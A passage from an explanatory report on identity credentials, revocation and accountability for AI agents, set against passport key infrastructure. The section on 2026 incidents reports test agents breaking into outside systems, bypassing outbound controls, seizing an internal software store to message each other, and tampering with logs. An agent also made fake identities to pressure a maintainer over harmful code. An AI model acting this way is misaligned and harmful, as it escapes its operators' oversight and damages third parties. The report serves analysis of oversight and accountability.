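Card networks can help only when somebody pays by card. They have little to offer a library, a tax office or a site that only answers searches. Two companies dominate card payments in many countries, so a merchant that objects to their rules for agents may have no alternative. The networks might also refuse agents for lawful businesses that they consider bad for their own reputation.

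#### Open registries

Anyone could list an agent's keys and owner in an open registry without approval from a company or government. This would suit hobbyists, researchers and small operators. Several organisations could keep copies so that none of them could remove an entry unnoticed.

An entry in such a registry proves very little by itself. If registration is free, an operator with a bad record can register again under another name, and if it is expensive, the registry loses much of its appeal. Public logs of web certificates make it easier to notice when somebody has issued a false certificate, although they don't certify that anybody is honest. An open registry of agents' keys could help in the same modest way, and would also give newcomers a place to build up a history.

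### Accepting several issuers

A website can rely on different candidates for different facts. In Jane's case, the train company could rely on a web certificate authority to confirm that Rail Helper controls its domain, on the train company's own sign-in page for Jane's permission, and on the card network for the payment. Each issuer would then vouch only for what it can check.

This limits the damage when an issuer fails, as it does when a country loses control of its signing key. Someone who stole the card network's key could forge approval for a payment, but not Jane's permission or Rail Helper's signature. Sharif's single certificate for owner, permissions and trust level would not have this protection, because one stolen key could forge all three.

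Small websites would still need help deciding which issuers to accept, and would probably install a list compiled by someone else. Cloudflare has published a format for lists of operators' key directories, which makes this possible. It would be healthier if several organisations published lists, so that websites could compare them and stop using a publisher that behaved badly. Comparing them would be of little use if they all copied Cloudflare's list.

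The PKD is one model for a shared list that its users pay for and whose board they nominate. It is not expensive, with ICAO's budget for it and the PKD operators' charges for 104 active participants totaling about $1.9 million for 2026. A directory for agents would have to handle many more keys and much faster changes, but agent operators and websites could probably share the cost. Agreeing on who may join and who may expel members would be harder. The PKD largely avoids that problem because it serves states and a few other established issuers, and lets each border authority decide which of them to trust.

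## Withdrawing trust: revocation, expiry and ageing keys

A border authority that trusts Utopia's passports may later have to stop trusting some of them. A traveller may lose a passport, the passport office may lose control of a signing key, or a key may become too weak to be safe. Withdrawing trust before the stated expiry date is called *revocation*. It works only if everyone who might accept the credential learns of it. They can check expiry without being told, by comparing the stated date with the current one.

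### One passport, one signer or one country

Suppose Utopia issues 400,000 passports a year, replaces its document signer every three months, and replaces its country signing key every four years. It can withdraw trust at three levels:

| What Utopia withdraws | Who acts | How other countries find out | Passports affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passport | The holder reports the loss and Utopia cancels the passport | INTERPOL's database | 1 |
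| One document signer | Utopia's country signing authority | A certificate revocation list | 100,000 |
| One country signing key | Utopia, then every border authority that holds the certificate | A direct warning from Utopia's government, as well as a revocation list | 1.6 million |

A *certificate revocation list* is a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates that an authority has withdrawn. It can't single out a stolen passport, because the certificate on the passport's chip belongs to the document signer and is also on 99,999 other passports.

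Unlike passports, Estonian identity cards each have their own certificates, so Estonia can withdraw one card at a time. In 2017 it suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards after researchers found a flaw in the chips that could let somebody calculate the private keys.

When a state revokes a document signer, Rajeshkumar says, border authorities should no longer treat the passports it signed as trusted electronic passports. Their holders can usually still travel, since an officer can inspect the booklet, but automated gates should turn them away. Utopia can't easily spare the honest holders by setting a cut-off date and asking other states to trust passports signed before it. If somebody copied the signer's key in June, the passports Utopia signed in April are genuine, but whoever has the key can also put an April date on a forgery.

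A compromised country signing key is harder to deal with, because the country authority signs its revocation lists with that key, and anyone who stole it could sign lists too. Other governments therefore need to hear from Utopia through a separate channel, and each has to remove the certificate from its own systems, since no higher authority can do it for them.

In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates for Google and other websites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the Dutch government, which had used them for its own websites, had to replace the certificates quickly.

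No state appears to have published a similar account of a compromised passport signer. Rajeshkumar says document signers "do get revoked", but gives no example, and ICAO says fraud is rarely the reason. States may also prefer not to disclose such incidents.

### INTERPOL's list of lost and stolen documents

A border officer searches INTERPOL's database of stolen and lost travel documents to check whether anyone has reported a passport stolen. Only the issuing country can add a document to the database. The officer's system looks up the document rather than its chip, so the search works just as well for passports without chips.

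INTERPOL's database of stolen and lost travel documents (SLTD) began in June 2002. By January 2006 it had more than 10 million records from 93 countries and the UN mission in Kosovo, many of them for blank documents, according to INTERPOL (2006). INTERPOL's *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)* now reports about 138 million records, which also cover documents that states have revoked or declared invalid.

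Officials searched INTERPOL's database of lost and stolen travel documents 3.6 billion times in 2023 and got 232,423 matches, or about one for every 15,500 searches. American signature checks led to only one arrest for every 250,000 passports, but a match is much weaker evidence of a crime than an arrest. Some matches probably come from travellers who reported a passport lost, later found it and forgot it was no longer valid. INTERPOL warns people not to travel on such a passport, because officials will seize it.

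A stolen passport doesn't appear in the database until the holder notices the loss, reports it, and the issuing country passes the report on. If this takes three days, the passport will pass every check during that time except the comparison of the thief's face with the photo. INTERPOL also lets approved companies screen documents when customers book tickets, which gives the police more time to respond to a match. But a passport stolen after the booking would pass that screening, so border authorities still have to search the database again.

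Countries also differ in how reliably they report. In November 2025, ICAO's advisory group on travel documents supported work to measure whether countries follow the rules on reporting to INTERPOL, according to ICAO's *TAG/TRIP/5 Report* (2025).

Letting only the issuing country add a document prevents a hostile government from cancelling another country's passports. It doesn't protect travellers from their own government, which could report a critic's passport as stolen.

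### Missing revocation lists

Rajeshkumar reported in 2022 that the PKD had revocation lists from 47 countries. Border authorities could get another 16 from addresses given in the certificates. Together, these 63 lists covered at most 42% of the more than 150 issuing countries. He had also examined 45 lists in December 2021 and found errors in six and less serious problems in two more.

An empty revocation list is still useful, because it shows a border authority that the state has withdrawn nothing. Without a list, the authority can't tell whether every signer is sound or the state has failed to announce a problem. Lists also expire, because an old one can't show recent withdrawals.

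Nobody seems to have published a newer count. The PKD has gained participants since then, but participants may not keep their lists up to date. In May 2025 the company running the PKD began warning participants when their country certificates and revocation lists were about to expire, and ICAO says this improved the data. A replacement system introduced in March 2026 has statistical tools to help participants upload on time. The chair of the PKD's board, de Jonge (2025), still listed complete and timely use by all participants as a goal.

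A new count would not be difficult, because ICAO's public download site includes the revocation lists. Somebody could download them every month and record which countries had a list, whether it had expired, and whether its signature was valid.

These gaps probably let very few false passports through in an ordinary year, because states rarely revoke signers for fraud. But if somebody stole a signing key, every border without the latest revocation list would keep accepting false passports made with that key, perhaps for years.

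### Keys that must last fourteen years

ICAO recommends using a document signer's private key for at most three months. The certificate has to stay valid much longer, because border systems need it until the last passport signed with that key expires. For ten-year passports, that is ten years and three months, according to *Encryption and encoding of facial images into quick response and high capacity* (2022).

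The country signing key has to stay secure for even longer. If Utopia uses one for four years, it may certify a new document signer on the last day, and border systems will rely on that signer for another ten years and three months. A country key that Utopia creates in January 2027 must therefore stay secure until about April 2041, although Utopia stops signing with it in 2031.

ICAO's Master List, which has to keep old certificates for this reason, had grown to 597 by 24 September 2026, according to ICAO (2026).

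A country can replace an ageing key by issuing a *link certificate*, a statement signed with the old key that the new key belongs to the same authority. Anyone who trusts the old key can then accept the new one without another delivery by courier. ICAO did this in March 2026, when it renewed the authority that signs its list of health certificates. A link certificate is no use if the old key has been stolen, because the thief could sign one too.

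Keys also weaken with age, even if nobody steals them. The toy key that Bob used to sign his message to Alice shows why. His public key consists of the number 3 and the divisor 33. Anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. Multiplying Bob's private key by 3 and dividing by 20 must leave a remainder of 1, so the private key is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21.

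An RSA key is safe only while nobody can factor the large number it contains. By 2020, researchers had factored an 829-bit number from a long-running public challenge.

By the usual formula for the method they used, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 200 billion times as much. A 1,024-bit key is therefore a poor choice for a passport that must last ten years, but 2,048-bit keys are not in immediate danger from ordinary computers.

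ICAO's advisory group has endorsed a minimum of 2,048 bits for RSA keys in passports, except for active authentication. The exception is defensible because a broken active authentication key lets somebody copy one chip, whereas a broken signing key affects every passport that depends on it. The group also set dates for retiring 3DES, an old encryption method. States must stop issuing passports that use it by 2028 and have them all out of circulation by 2038, so even this fairly simple change will take more than ten years.

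### Preparing for quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could factor an RSA key using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. The same approach would break elliptic curve signatures, the main alternative to RSA. An appendix to ICAO's *Quantum Safe Mechanisms for the Document Issuing PKI and Passive Authentication* (2025) rates the threat to passive authentication as the most severe, because it would affect every passport a state had issued.

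In May 2026 Hornek listed three possible ways for ICAO to move to signatures that resist quantum computers.

*Two separate systems* would let a state keep its current PKI and run a new one alongside it. Border authorities with older passport readers could carry on as before while others switched. The state would have to pay for and protect both systems.

*Two linked systems* proposes hybrid certificates that combine old and new signature methods. This offers some protection if a new method turns out to have a flaw, but only if the reader requires both signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the weaker method.

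*A new system only* would be the simplest option to run in the long term. But a border authority that hadn't updated its readers couldn't check the new passports, and border authorities have been slow to update.

ICAO's advisory group was divided between hybrid and purely new signatures, and agreed to explore both. The new methods need larger keys and more computing resources, which is awkward on a passport chip. Hybrid signatures seem the safer choice for the first passports to use the new methods, provided ICAO sets a date after which readers must require both the old and the new signature.

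Hornek also listed longer keys and shorter-lived passports as ways to reduce the risk in the meantime. By the usual formula, doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring about a billion times harder for an ordinary computer. The same change makes factoring only eight times harder for a quantum computer running a simple version of Shor's method, because the work grows with the cube of the key's length. Longer keys may help against the first quantum computers that can break keys, but probably not for long.

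Shorter validity also helps, because passports with old signatures expire sooner. States in the advisory group agreed that they should issue quantum-safe passports by 2035 at the latest. If Utopia switches at the start of that year, its last ten-year passports with old signatures will expire in 2045. Five-year passports would bring this forward to 2040, but citizens would have to renew twice as often and passport offices would have about twice as many applications to check.

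New passports won't remove the danger while borders still accept the old ones, because a forger would imitate an old one. The date when borders stop accepting old signatures therefore matters more than the date when states start using new ones. If a powerful quantum computer arrives before borders stop accepting old signatures, border authorities will have to treat the chips in many genuine passports as unverified.

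Manufacturers have developed quantum-safe chips. INCERT, which is helping to lead international work on standards for these signatures, is building a prototype for travel documents. States are reaching agreement more slowly. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, ICAO still described the work as preparation for a long-term transition. The advisory group expects to consider specifications at its next meeting, planned for June 2027.

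### How long a stolen agent credential works

An AI agent's credential doesn't have to last ten years, as many passports do, because an operator can replace it automatically. Shorter lifetimes give websites much better protection against stolen credentials than border authorities have against stolen passports.

Suppose somebody steals a credential from Rail Helper's ticket agent and uses it to make one request a second. The thief can make up to 86,400 requests if the credential lasts a day, but only 300 if it lasts five minutes. On average, the thief would make about half as many, because the theft could happen at any point in the credential's life.

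The table compares this with other ways of withdrawing trust.

| Method | How a website learns that the credential is no longer good | Requests that may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One-day credential | It reaches its expiry time | Up to 86,400 after the theft |
| Five-minute credential | It reaches its expiry time | Up to 300 after the theft |
| Status list, updated hourly | The website downloads a list of withdrawn credentials | Up to 3,600 after the issuer withdraws it |
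| Online check | The website asks the issuer about every request | Almost none after the issuer withdraws it |
| Token revocation | The issuer cancels the token, and websites must ask or wait for a message | Depends on how quickly the news spreads |

Expiry limits the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it, while the other methods help only after somebody has noticed and told the issuer. If Rail Helper takes two hours to discover the theft, the thief makes 7,200 requests before an online check can stop them. With an hourly status list, the thief could make another 3,600.

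Short expiry times may not stop a thief who has taken over the agent's machine instead of copying one credential, because the machine could keep renewing credentials for the thief. With five-minute credentials and a two-hour delay, the total could then reach 7,500. Short-lived credentials work best when the issuer checks the machine again before each renewal, as SPIFFE allows.

Otsuka and colleagues report that Singapore's cybersecurity agency has called for organisations to use short-lived tokens for agents and keep a registry of trusted agents. They also describe *token vaults*, which hold the real credentials so that the agent never has them. The agent gives the vault a reference, and the vault either makes the request itself or supplies a token for that request alone. The operator can cut off the agent by cancelling the reference. This is a neat solution inside one organisation, although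 a break-in at the vault could expose every credential in it.

### What it costs to stay up to date

Five-minute credentials require at least 288 renewals a day for each agent. For Rail Helper's thousand copies, that is 288,000 a day, or a little over three a second, which an ordinary server can handle. Reliability is a bigger problem. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, every agent's credential will expire before the issuer comes back. With one-day credentials that agents renew at the last moment, the same failure would affect fewer than 1% of agents.

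Online checks depend even more heavily on the issuer, because a website needs the issuer's answer before it can accept a request. They also let the issuer track the agent. If Jane's agent visits a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a recruitment agency, the issuer learns about all three. Passport checks avoid this, because border authorities download certificates and revocation lists in advance.

A *status list* works similarly for websites. The issuer assigns each credential a position on a list and changes a single bit there when it withdraws the credential. A list for a million credentials takes 125,000 bytes before compression. The website downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the website is checking.

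The right choice depends on the request. A train company could accept a five-minute credential for a timetable search without further checks. Before taking £74, it should check whether Jane has withdrawn her permission. If the train company issued Jane's token, it can easily do this from its own records, without revealing the purchase to anyone else or relying on another company's server.

An operator's shared signing key is more like a document signer than a single passport, because withdrawing it stops every copy of the agent that uses it. Under Web Bot Auth, Rail Helper can remove the key from its website, but a site that has saved the key may keep accepting it.

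### Helpers that still have permission

Withdrawing an agent's authority should also stop any helpers it has appointed. In the earlier example, Jane gave a travel agent program permission to buy tickets until 6 p.m. on Friday, and the program let a specialised ticket agent buy them until noon. If Jane withdraws her permission at 10 a.m., a seller that checks only the ticket agent's grant will accept the agent's orders for another two hours, which amounts to 7,200 requests at one a second.

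To prevent this, the seller has to be able to see the whole chain and check whether every grant in it is still in force. Relying on several issuers makes the check less reliable. If a chain has three grants from three issuers, and each issuer is reachable 99.9% of the time, all three are reachable only about 99.7% of the time.

The travel agent could instead give its helper five-minute grants and stop renewing them when Jane cancels. This works well if the travel agent is honest and running properly. But if Jane cancelled because somebody had taken over the travel agent, it may keep issuing grants, so the seller still needs a way to learn that Jane has withdrawn her original grant.

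The problem is greater when the helpers belong to other companies. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can act alone across a system only if it governs every agent in it. Rail Helper can shut down its own helpers in seconds, but if it has passed work to a hotel company's agent, it needs that company's cooperation. Before they start sharing work, the two companies should agree on how to recall authority.

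### When the message arrives but the agent carries on

An issuer can withdraw an agent's authority, receive confirmation that the revocation message arrived, and still fail to stop the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this failure in *gateways*, programs between agents and the tools they use. A gateway may store an agent's permission so that it doesn't have to check each time.

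Liu and colleagues divide revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The sending system puts a message in its queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's requests.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period of observation.

Many systems could report success at the third or fourth stage, although only the last two show that the agent has stopped.

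To demonstrate the difference, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on Amazon's cloud service and two receivers, each of which passed messages to four of the gateways. They withdrew an agent's authority and replayed 225 requests to change files or a database. When everything worked, the gateways refused all the requests. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the withdrawal message, but its four gateways allowed 112 of the 225 requests, and all 112 changes went through. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways again refused every request.

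Liu and colleagues got exactly the same result in all 30 rounds of the experiment, and again when they repeated it on a separate set of machines. This is less surprising given that they had assigned those 112 requests to the four gateways in advance. The figure of about 50% shows that a stored message is poor evidence that an agent has stopped, but it doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice.

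They also tested a live agent that could react to what happened. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further requests across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation message didn't reach the gateways, it made 344 further requests, which all got through, and changed files or data 145 times. The refusals seem to have made the agent give up sooner, but it completed few of its assigned tasks correctly, so a more capable one might behave differently.

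Requiring a receipt from every gateway helps, but Liu and colleagues found that it isn't quite enough. Only one of their eight test cases was a completed revocation. A rule that relied on stored messages wrongly reported success in the other seven. A rule that relied on gateways' receipts did so in five, because it didn't check whether any forbidden actions had gone through. Their own monitor, which checked for both receipts and forbidden actions, made no mistakes in these cases, although they had designed it with such faults in mind.

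Another remedy is to give messages a second route. In a simulation that blocked 20% of the routes to gateways, fewer than one forbidden request per gateway got through when there was an independent repair route, compared with about 50 when gateways regularly checked a log. With half the routes blocked, the repair route still worked well but needed more messages than the researchers had allowed for.

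A gateway that is completely cut off cannot receive a revocation message. A short expiry time can still protect it, because the gateway needs only a working clock to refuse an expired credential. Operators should therefore use revocation messages to stop an agent quickly, and short expiry times in case the messages fail.

### Actions already under way

People will often want to withdraw an agent's authority partway through a task. Suppose Jane withdraws her agent's authority after it has reserved a seat but before it has paid. The agent can safely stop, because the reservation will lapse. If it has paid but not yet collected the ticket, stopping at once could leave her with a charge and no ticket. If it has booked a train and is about to book a hotel, she may want it to cancel the train, but it no longer has permission.

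Liu and colleagues suggest that systems doing high-impact work could pause new requests until the gateways confirm the withdrawal, recheck permission before each request, or end the affected part of the task. They don't recommend one policy for every case, which seems right. Pausing is sensible for a bank transfer, but could do harm if the agent is halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another.

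An operator could prepare for this by giving a cancelled agent a much narrower permission to tidy up. Jane's agent might immediately lose the right to buy anything, but keep the right to cancel bookings and collect tickets for ten more minutes. This would be a mistake if she had cancelled the agent because somebody had taken it over, since the thief could then cancel her bookings. She needs two separate commands, one that lets the agent finish safely and one that stops it immediately.

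The train company can also help by checking Jane's permission immediately before it takes her money. A check at the start of the order is not enough if the agent then spends several minutes comparing seats. Once the payment has gone through, withdrawing the agent's credential won't return the £74, and Jane will have to ask for a refund.

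## From identity to accountability

If Jane's agent buys the wrong ticket, she knows which company to complain to. Somebody whose computers a stranger's agent has damaged may have no idea. Supporters of agent credentials often argue that verified identity would make agents accountable, because a victim could find whoever was behind an agent and ask a court or regulator to act. The argument has five premises:

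1. The credential names a real party.
2. Investigators can tie the harmful action to the credential.
3. Records of the action survive.
4. A court or regulator can reach the named party.
5. That party could have prevented the harm.

Checking a signature helps mainly with the first two.

### The jobs a passport leaves to others

A passport says who a traveller is. Visas, watchlists and courts determine what the traveller may do and what happens afterwards. AI agents have some equivalents:

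| Job | For travellers | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who it is | Passport | Operator's key or company identifier |
| Give permission | Visa and the officer's decision | Principal's mandate and the website's own rules |
| Warn of known risks | Police watchlists | Separate lists that websites and bot-protection companies keep |
| Investigate | Police | Police, the operator, and any outside researchers the operator lets in |
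| Decide who pays or goes to prison | Courts | Courts and regulators, acting against people and companies |

Watchlists are hard to adapt to AI agents, because an operator can give an agent a new key in seconds. A useful list would have to name operators, and somebody would have to hear appeals from operators listed by mistake.

### How investigators traced the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the test's tasks.

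Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, AI agents carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model they used. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its test. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 20 July, the two companies connected the test to the attack, and OpenAI announced the connection a day later.

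OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had both believed the models had no internet access. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

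The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten of the runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a person who maintained the project, but a maintainer refused the code.

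AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI later told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted.

In all these cases, the operator's own records identified its agents. No victim traced the agents to the operator by checking a credential.

### Naming the right party

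A credential can name a registered company without revealing who controls it. Arbel and colleagues point out that even well-meaning people have a reason to make their agents hard to trace, because any agent might expose them to a lawsuit. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

The best reply is that a credential can make the number of copies matter less. If an issuer has checked the operator's identity and every copy's key leads back to that operator, the thousandth copy is as easy to trace as the first. An operator could still use a false name, but only by deceiving the issuer.

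In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that real users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. An investigator who relied on those credentials would have accused the wrong people. Keys that never leave secure hardware would make this kind of misuse much harder, but investigators should still look for other evidence before they blame the person named in a credential.

### What a credential would have changed

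An agent that breaks into a network has no need to sign its requests. A website can refuse unsigned requests, but that does little against an agent that gets in through a security flaw.

Instead of relying on the agent, an operator could sign all traffic as it leaves the operator's network. This probably would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had bypassed the controls on outgoing traffic. Anthropic would have had to sign traffic from machines it thought had no internet connection.

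AISI knew about its connection, so signing the agent's requests could have helped more. If GitHub had checked the signatures, it could have linked the fake accounts to AISI and called the institute, perhaps up to three days earlier. But the agent sent some of its traffic through an anonymity network, and AISI could not easily have signed those requests in a way that GitHub would see.

Separate credentials would also have helped OpenAI. The company had given many agents the same credential for an internal software store, and the agents used it to leave one another messages. If each agent had had its own credential, OpenAI could have seen more easily which agent had written each message. The company removed the shared credential from new work in early July, after agents had taken control of the store.

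These incidents are a hard test for credentials because the agents were trying to break into systems. Credentials should work better in ordinary use, where an operator wants websites to recognise its agents. If a fault in Rail Helper's software sent the train company a million searches overnight, the company could use the signature to find out whom to call.

### Records that survive

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It used AI to do this in hours and says the work would usually have taken days. Because Hugging Face and OpenAI had kept separate records, each could check what the other had found.

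Agents can also damage the evidence. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to cheat in the test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

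An operator can make tampering with a log easier to detect by including in each entry a hash of the previous one and sending the latest hash to an outside party every few minutes. If somebody later changes an old entry, the hashes that follow no longer match the outside copy. This method can't show whether an entry was true when the operator recorded it.

Signed requests help because the website can keep its own copies. An operator can't alter those copies, and it would have trouble denying that its key signed them.

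Somebody also has to search the records. Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because its first search left out some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for its Claude model to review. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four.

The transcripts also let Anthropic correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, as the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the transcripts with changed evidence and concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real.

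Operators have an interest in how these investigations turn out. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. For now, METR depends on the companies' consent. It spent six days at OpenAI, and its first agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks unless both sides extend it.

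Air travel has a better arrangement under ICAO's rules, in which states investigate accidents to prevent more of them and leave blame to separate proceedings. A body that investigated AI agent incidents in the same way could demand records that an operator would rather not share.

### Reaching somebody who can pay

A victim may know exactly who ran an agent and still get no compensation. Arbel and colleagues note that the operator may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. A state can often ask another state to hand over a suspect, but it has no simple way to collect damages from a small company overseas.

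Governments could put pressure on such companies through businesses within their reach. A foreign operator may need American customers, a payment provider or rented computers, and Arbel and colleagues suggest enforcing rules through dependencies like these. This should work against operators that want to do business openly, but it is less promising against somebody who uses a downloaded model at home for fraud.

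The 2026 incidents hardly test this premise, because OpenAI and Anthropic are large American companies and AISI is part of the British government. A small operator is a harder case. Suppose Rail Helper could spend £2,000 on monitoring that would cut the chance of a £100,000 accident from 15% to 5%. The monitoring is clearly worthwhile, since it prevents £10,000 of damage on average. But if Rail Helper cares only about its own money, it will buy the monitoring only if:

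*c* < *q* × *d* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *c* is the cost of the monitoring, *d* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *H* is the harm, *A* is what the company owns, and *q* is the chance that the victim traces the company and wins in court.

| Chance of tracing and winning | Company's assets | Average saving from monitoring | Does it buy the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1 million | £1,000 | No |
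| 50% | £1 million | £5,000 | Yes |
| 50% | £5,000 | £250 | No |
| 100% | £5,000 | £500 | No |

A credential can raise *q*, the victim's chance of winning, and that is enough to change the decision of a company with £1 million. It doesn't change *A*, the company's assets, so a company with £5,000 has too little to lose even if the victim is certain to win. Insurance could help if the insurer charged less for agents with good monitoring.

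### Whether anyone could have prevented the harm

Arbel and colleagues argue for penalising agents themselves, partly because they think even careful owners often can't prevent the harm their agents cause. They compare such an owner to Walmart if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage.

The 2026 incidents don't support this very well, because the operators had several chances to act. OpenAI's agents began misusing its software store in May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after finding that agents had gained control of it. But it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

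Anthropic says checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs in real time would have helped. AISI had no system designed to monitor its test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

How to divide the responsibility is less clear. Anthropic trained the models and ran the tests, while its partner built the environment with the unintended connection. AISI switched off filters and allowed internet access, but Anthropic had trained the model that created the fake identities. A credential naming one operator would not show a court how much each party should pay.

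Sometimes no single party could have prevented the harm. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no one organisation can control. Suppose two travel companies' agents each release a seat and search again whenever the price changes. Their searches could keep changing the price and overload the train company's website, although either agent alone would have been harmless.

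A legislature could remove the fifth premise by making operators pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Many countries do this for certain dangerous activities. It would encourage operators to consider whether a risky test was worth running. But it could also give other companies less reason to protect themselves, and Anthropic's models got into some systems through basic weaknesses. Courts could deal with this by reducing the damages when the victim had been careless.

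### What current law already provides

Victims can already sue the people and companies behind AI systems. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The passenger didn't need an agent credential to identify the airline, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website.

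Since 2000, American federal law has allowed software to form a contract, provided that the software's actions are legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. A signed mandate would be useful evidence that they are. American employers are liable for much of what employees do in their jobs, and for choosing or supervising them carelessly. Courts would probably have to apply these rules to AI agents by analogy, because they are not legal persons.

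Criminal law fits less well, because the main American hacking law covers intentional access without permission, and OpenAI says its models' actions were unintended. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

New European rules on product liability apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They cover software, and victims don't have to prove the maker was careless. But only individuals can claim compensation under them, so a company such as Hugging Face could not.

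California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has already said that the agents were its own, so the main question in the case is whether it should have prevented the attack.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed their incidents. The Commission may have difficulty showing that European law applies. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

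A better credential would not settle either dispute. It would matter more if an operator denied that an agent was its own, or if no operator claimed the agent.

### Registries and companies for agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry for the AI-run companies described earlier. It would list each company's owners, its public keys and what each key may do. A bank lending to an ordinary company today might check a state register and then contact the managers to confirm their authority. With the proposed registry, the bank could check an agent's signature and permissions in milliseconds.

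Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no say in whether it was registered. Agents can falsely claim to be registered, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with or don't want the trouble of checking. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that take significant actions to register, and businesses to check their credentials. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agents caused.

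The threat of shared liability would encourage businesses to check agents, but it might also lead them to refuse every agent they couldn't verify, including honest ones with faulty credentials. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version that would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. This seems a better place to start, because mistakes in those areas do more harm and many of the businesses already check their customers.

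The proposed companies would hold property in their own names, so a court could take it to compensate a victim. Owners would also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Wyoming and Tennessee already let some organisations that make decisions through software register as legal entities, so the legal change may be smaller than it sounds.

The main objection is that a company can also protect its owner from the victim's claims. Arbel and colleagues think users will want to keep most of their money out of an agent's reach. If Jane puts £500 into a company for her agent and the agent causes £20,000 of damage, the victim may get only £500 unless Jane was also at fault. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would be less drastic than a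 ban.

Ramil and colleagues propose that agents' owners pledge money in advance. They argue that settling disputes afterwards is too slow when a single bad decision can drain a financial fund instantly. A pledge helps the victim even if the owner disappears, but the right amount is hard to set. If Rail Helper pledges £50,000 for its thousand copies, that is plenty for one wrong ticket but only £50 per copy if they all fail together.

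### Tracking and the loss of anonymity

A system that can trace every harmful action can also trace harmless ones, such as a search for a refuge from a violent partner. A government could use the records to find its critics.

Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a payment card. A shop can see that a card is valid, while the bank knows the customer's name and reveals it only if the law requires. Similarly, a website would see which company an agent represented but would not usually learn who was behind it.

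This is hard to reconcile with a public register of owners, which they also propose. If Jane owned her agent's company, the train company could look her up. She would have more privacy if the public register named Rail Helper instead, and only Rail Helper knew which customer each agent served. But Rail Helper would then have a detailed record of what its customers do, which a thief could steal or a government could demand.

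Stricter rules for human accounts would have drawbacks too. GitHub could require every user to prove who they are, which would make fake accounts harder to create. But it would also expose or drive away programmers who contribute under pseudonyms, some of whom live under governments that might punish them.

### Credentials that hide the holder

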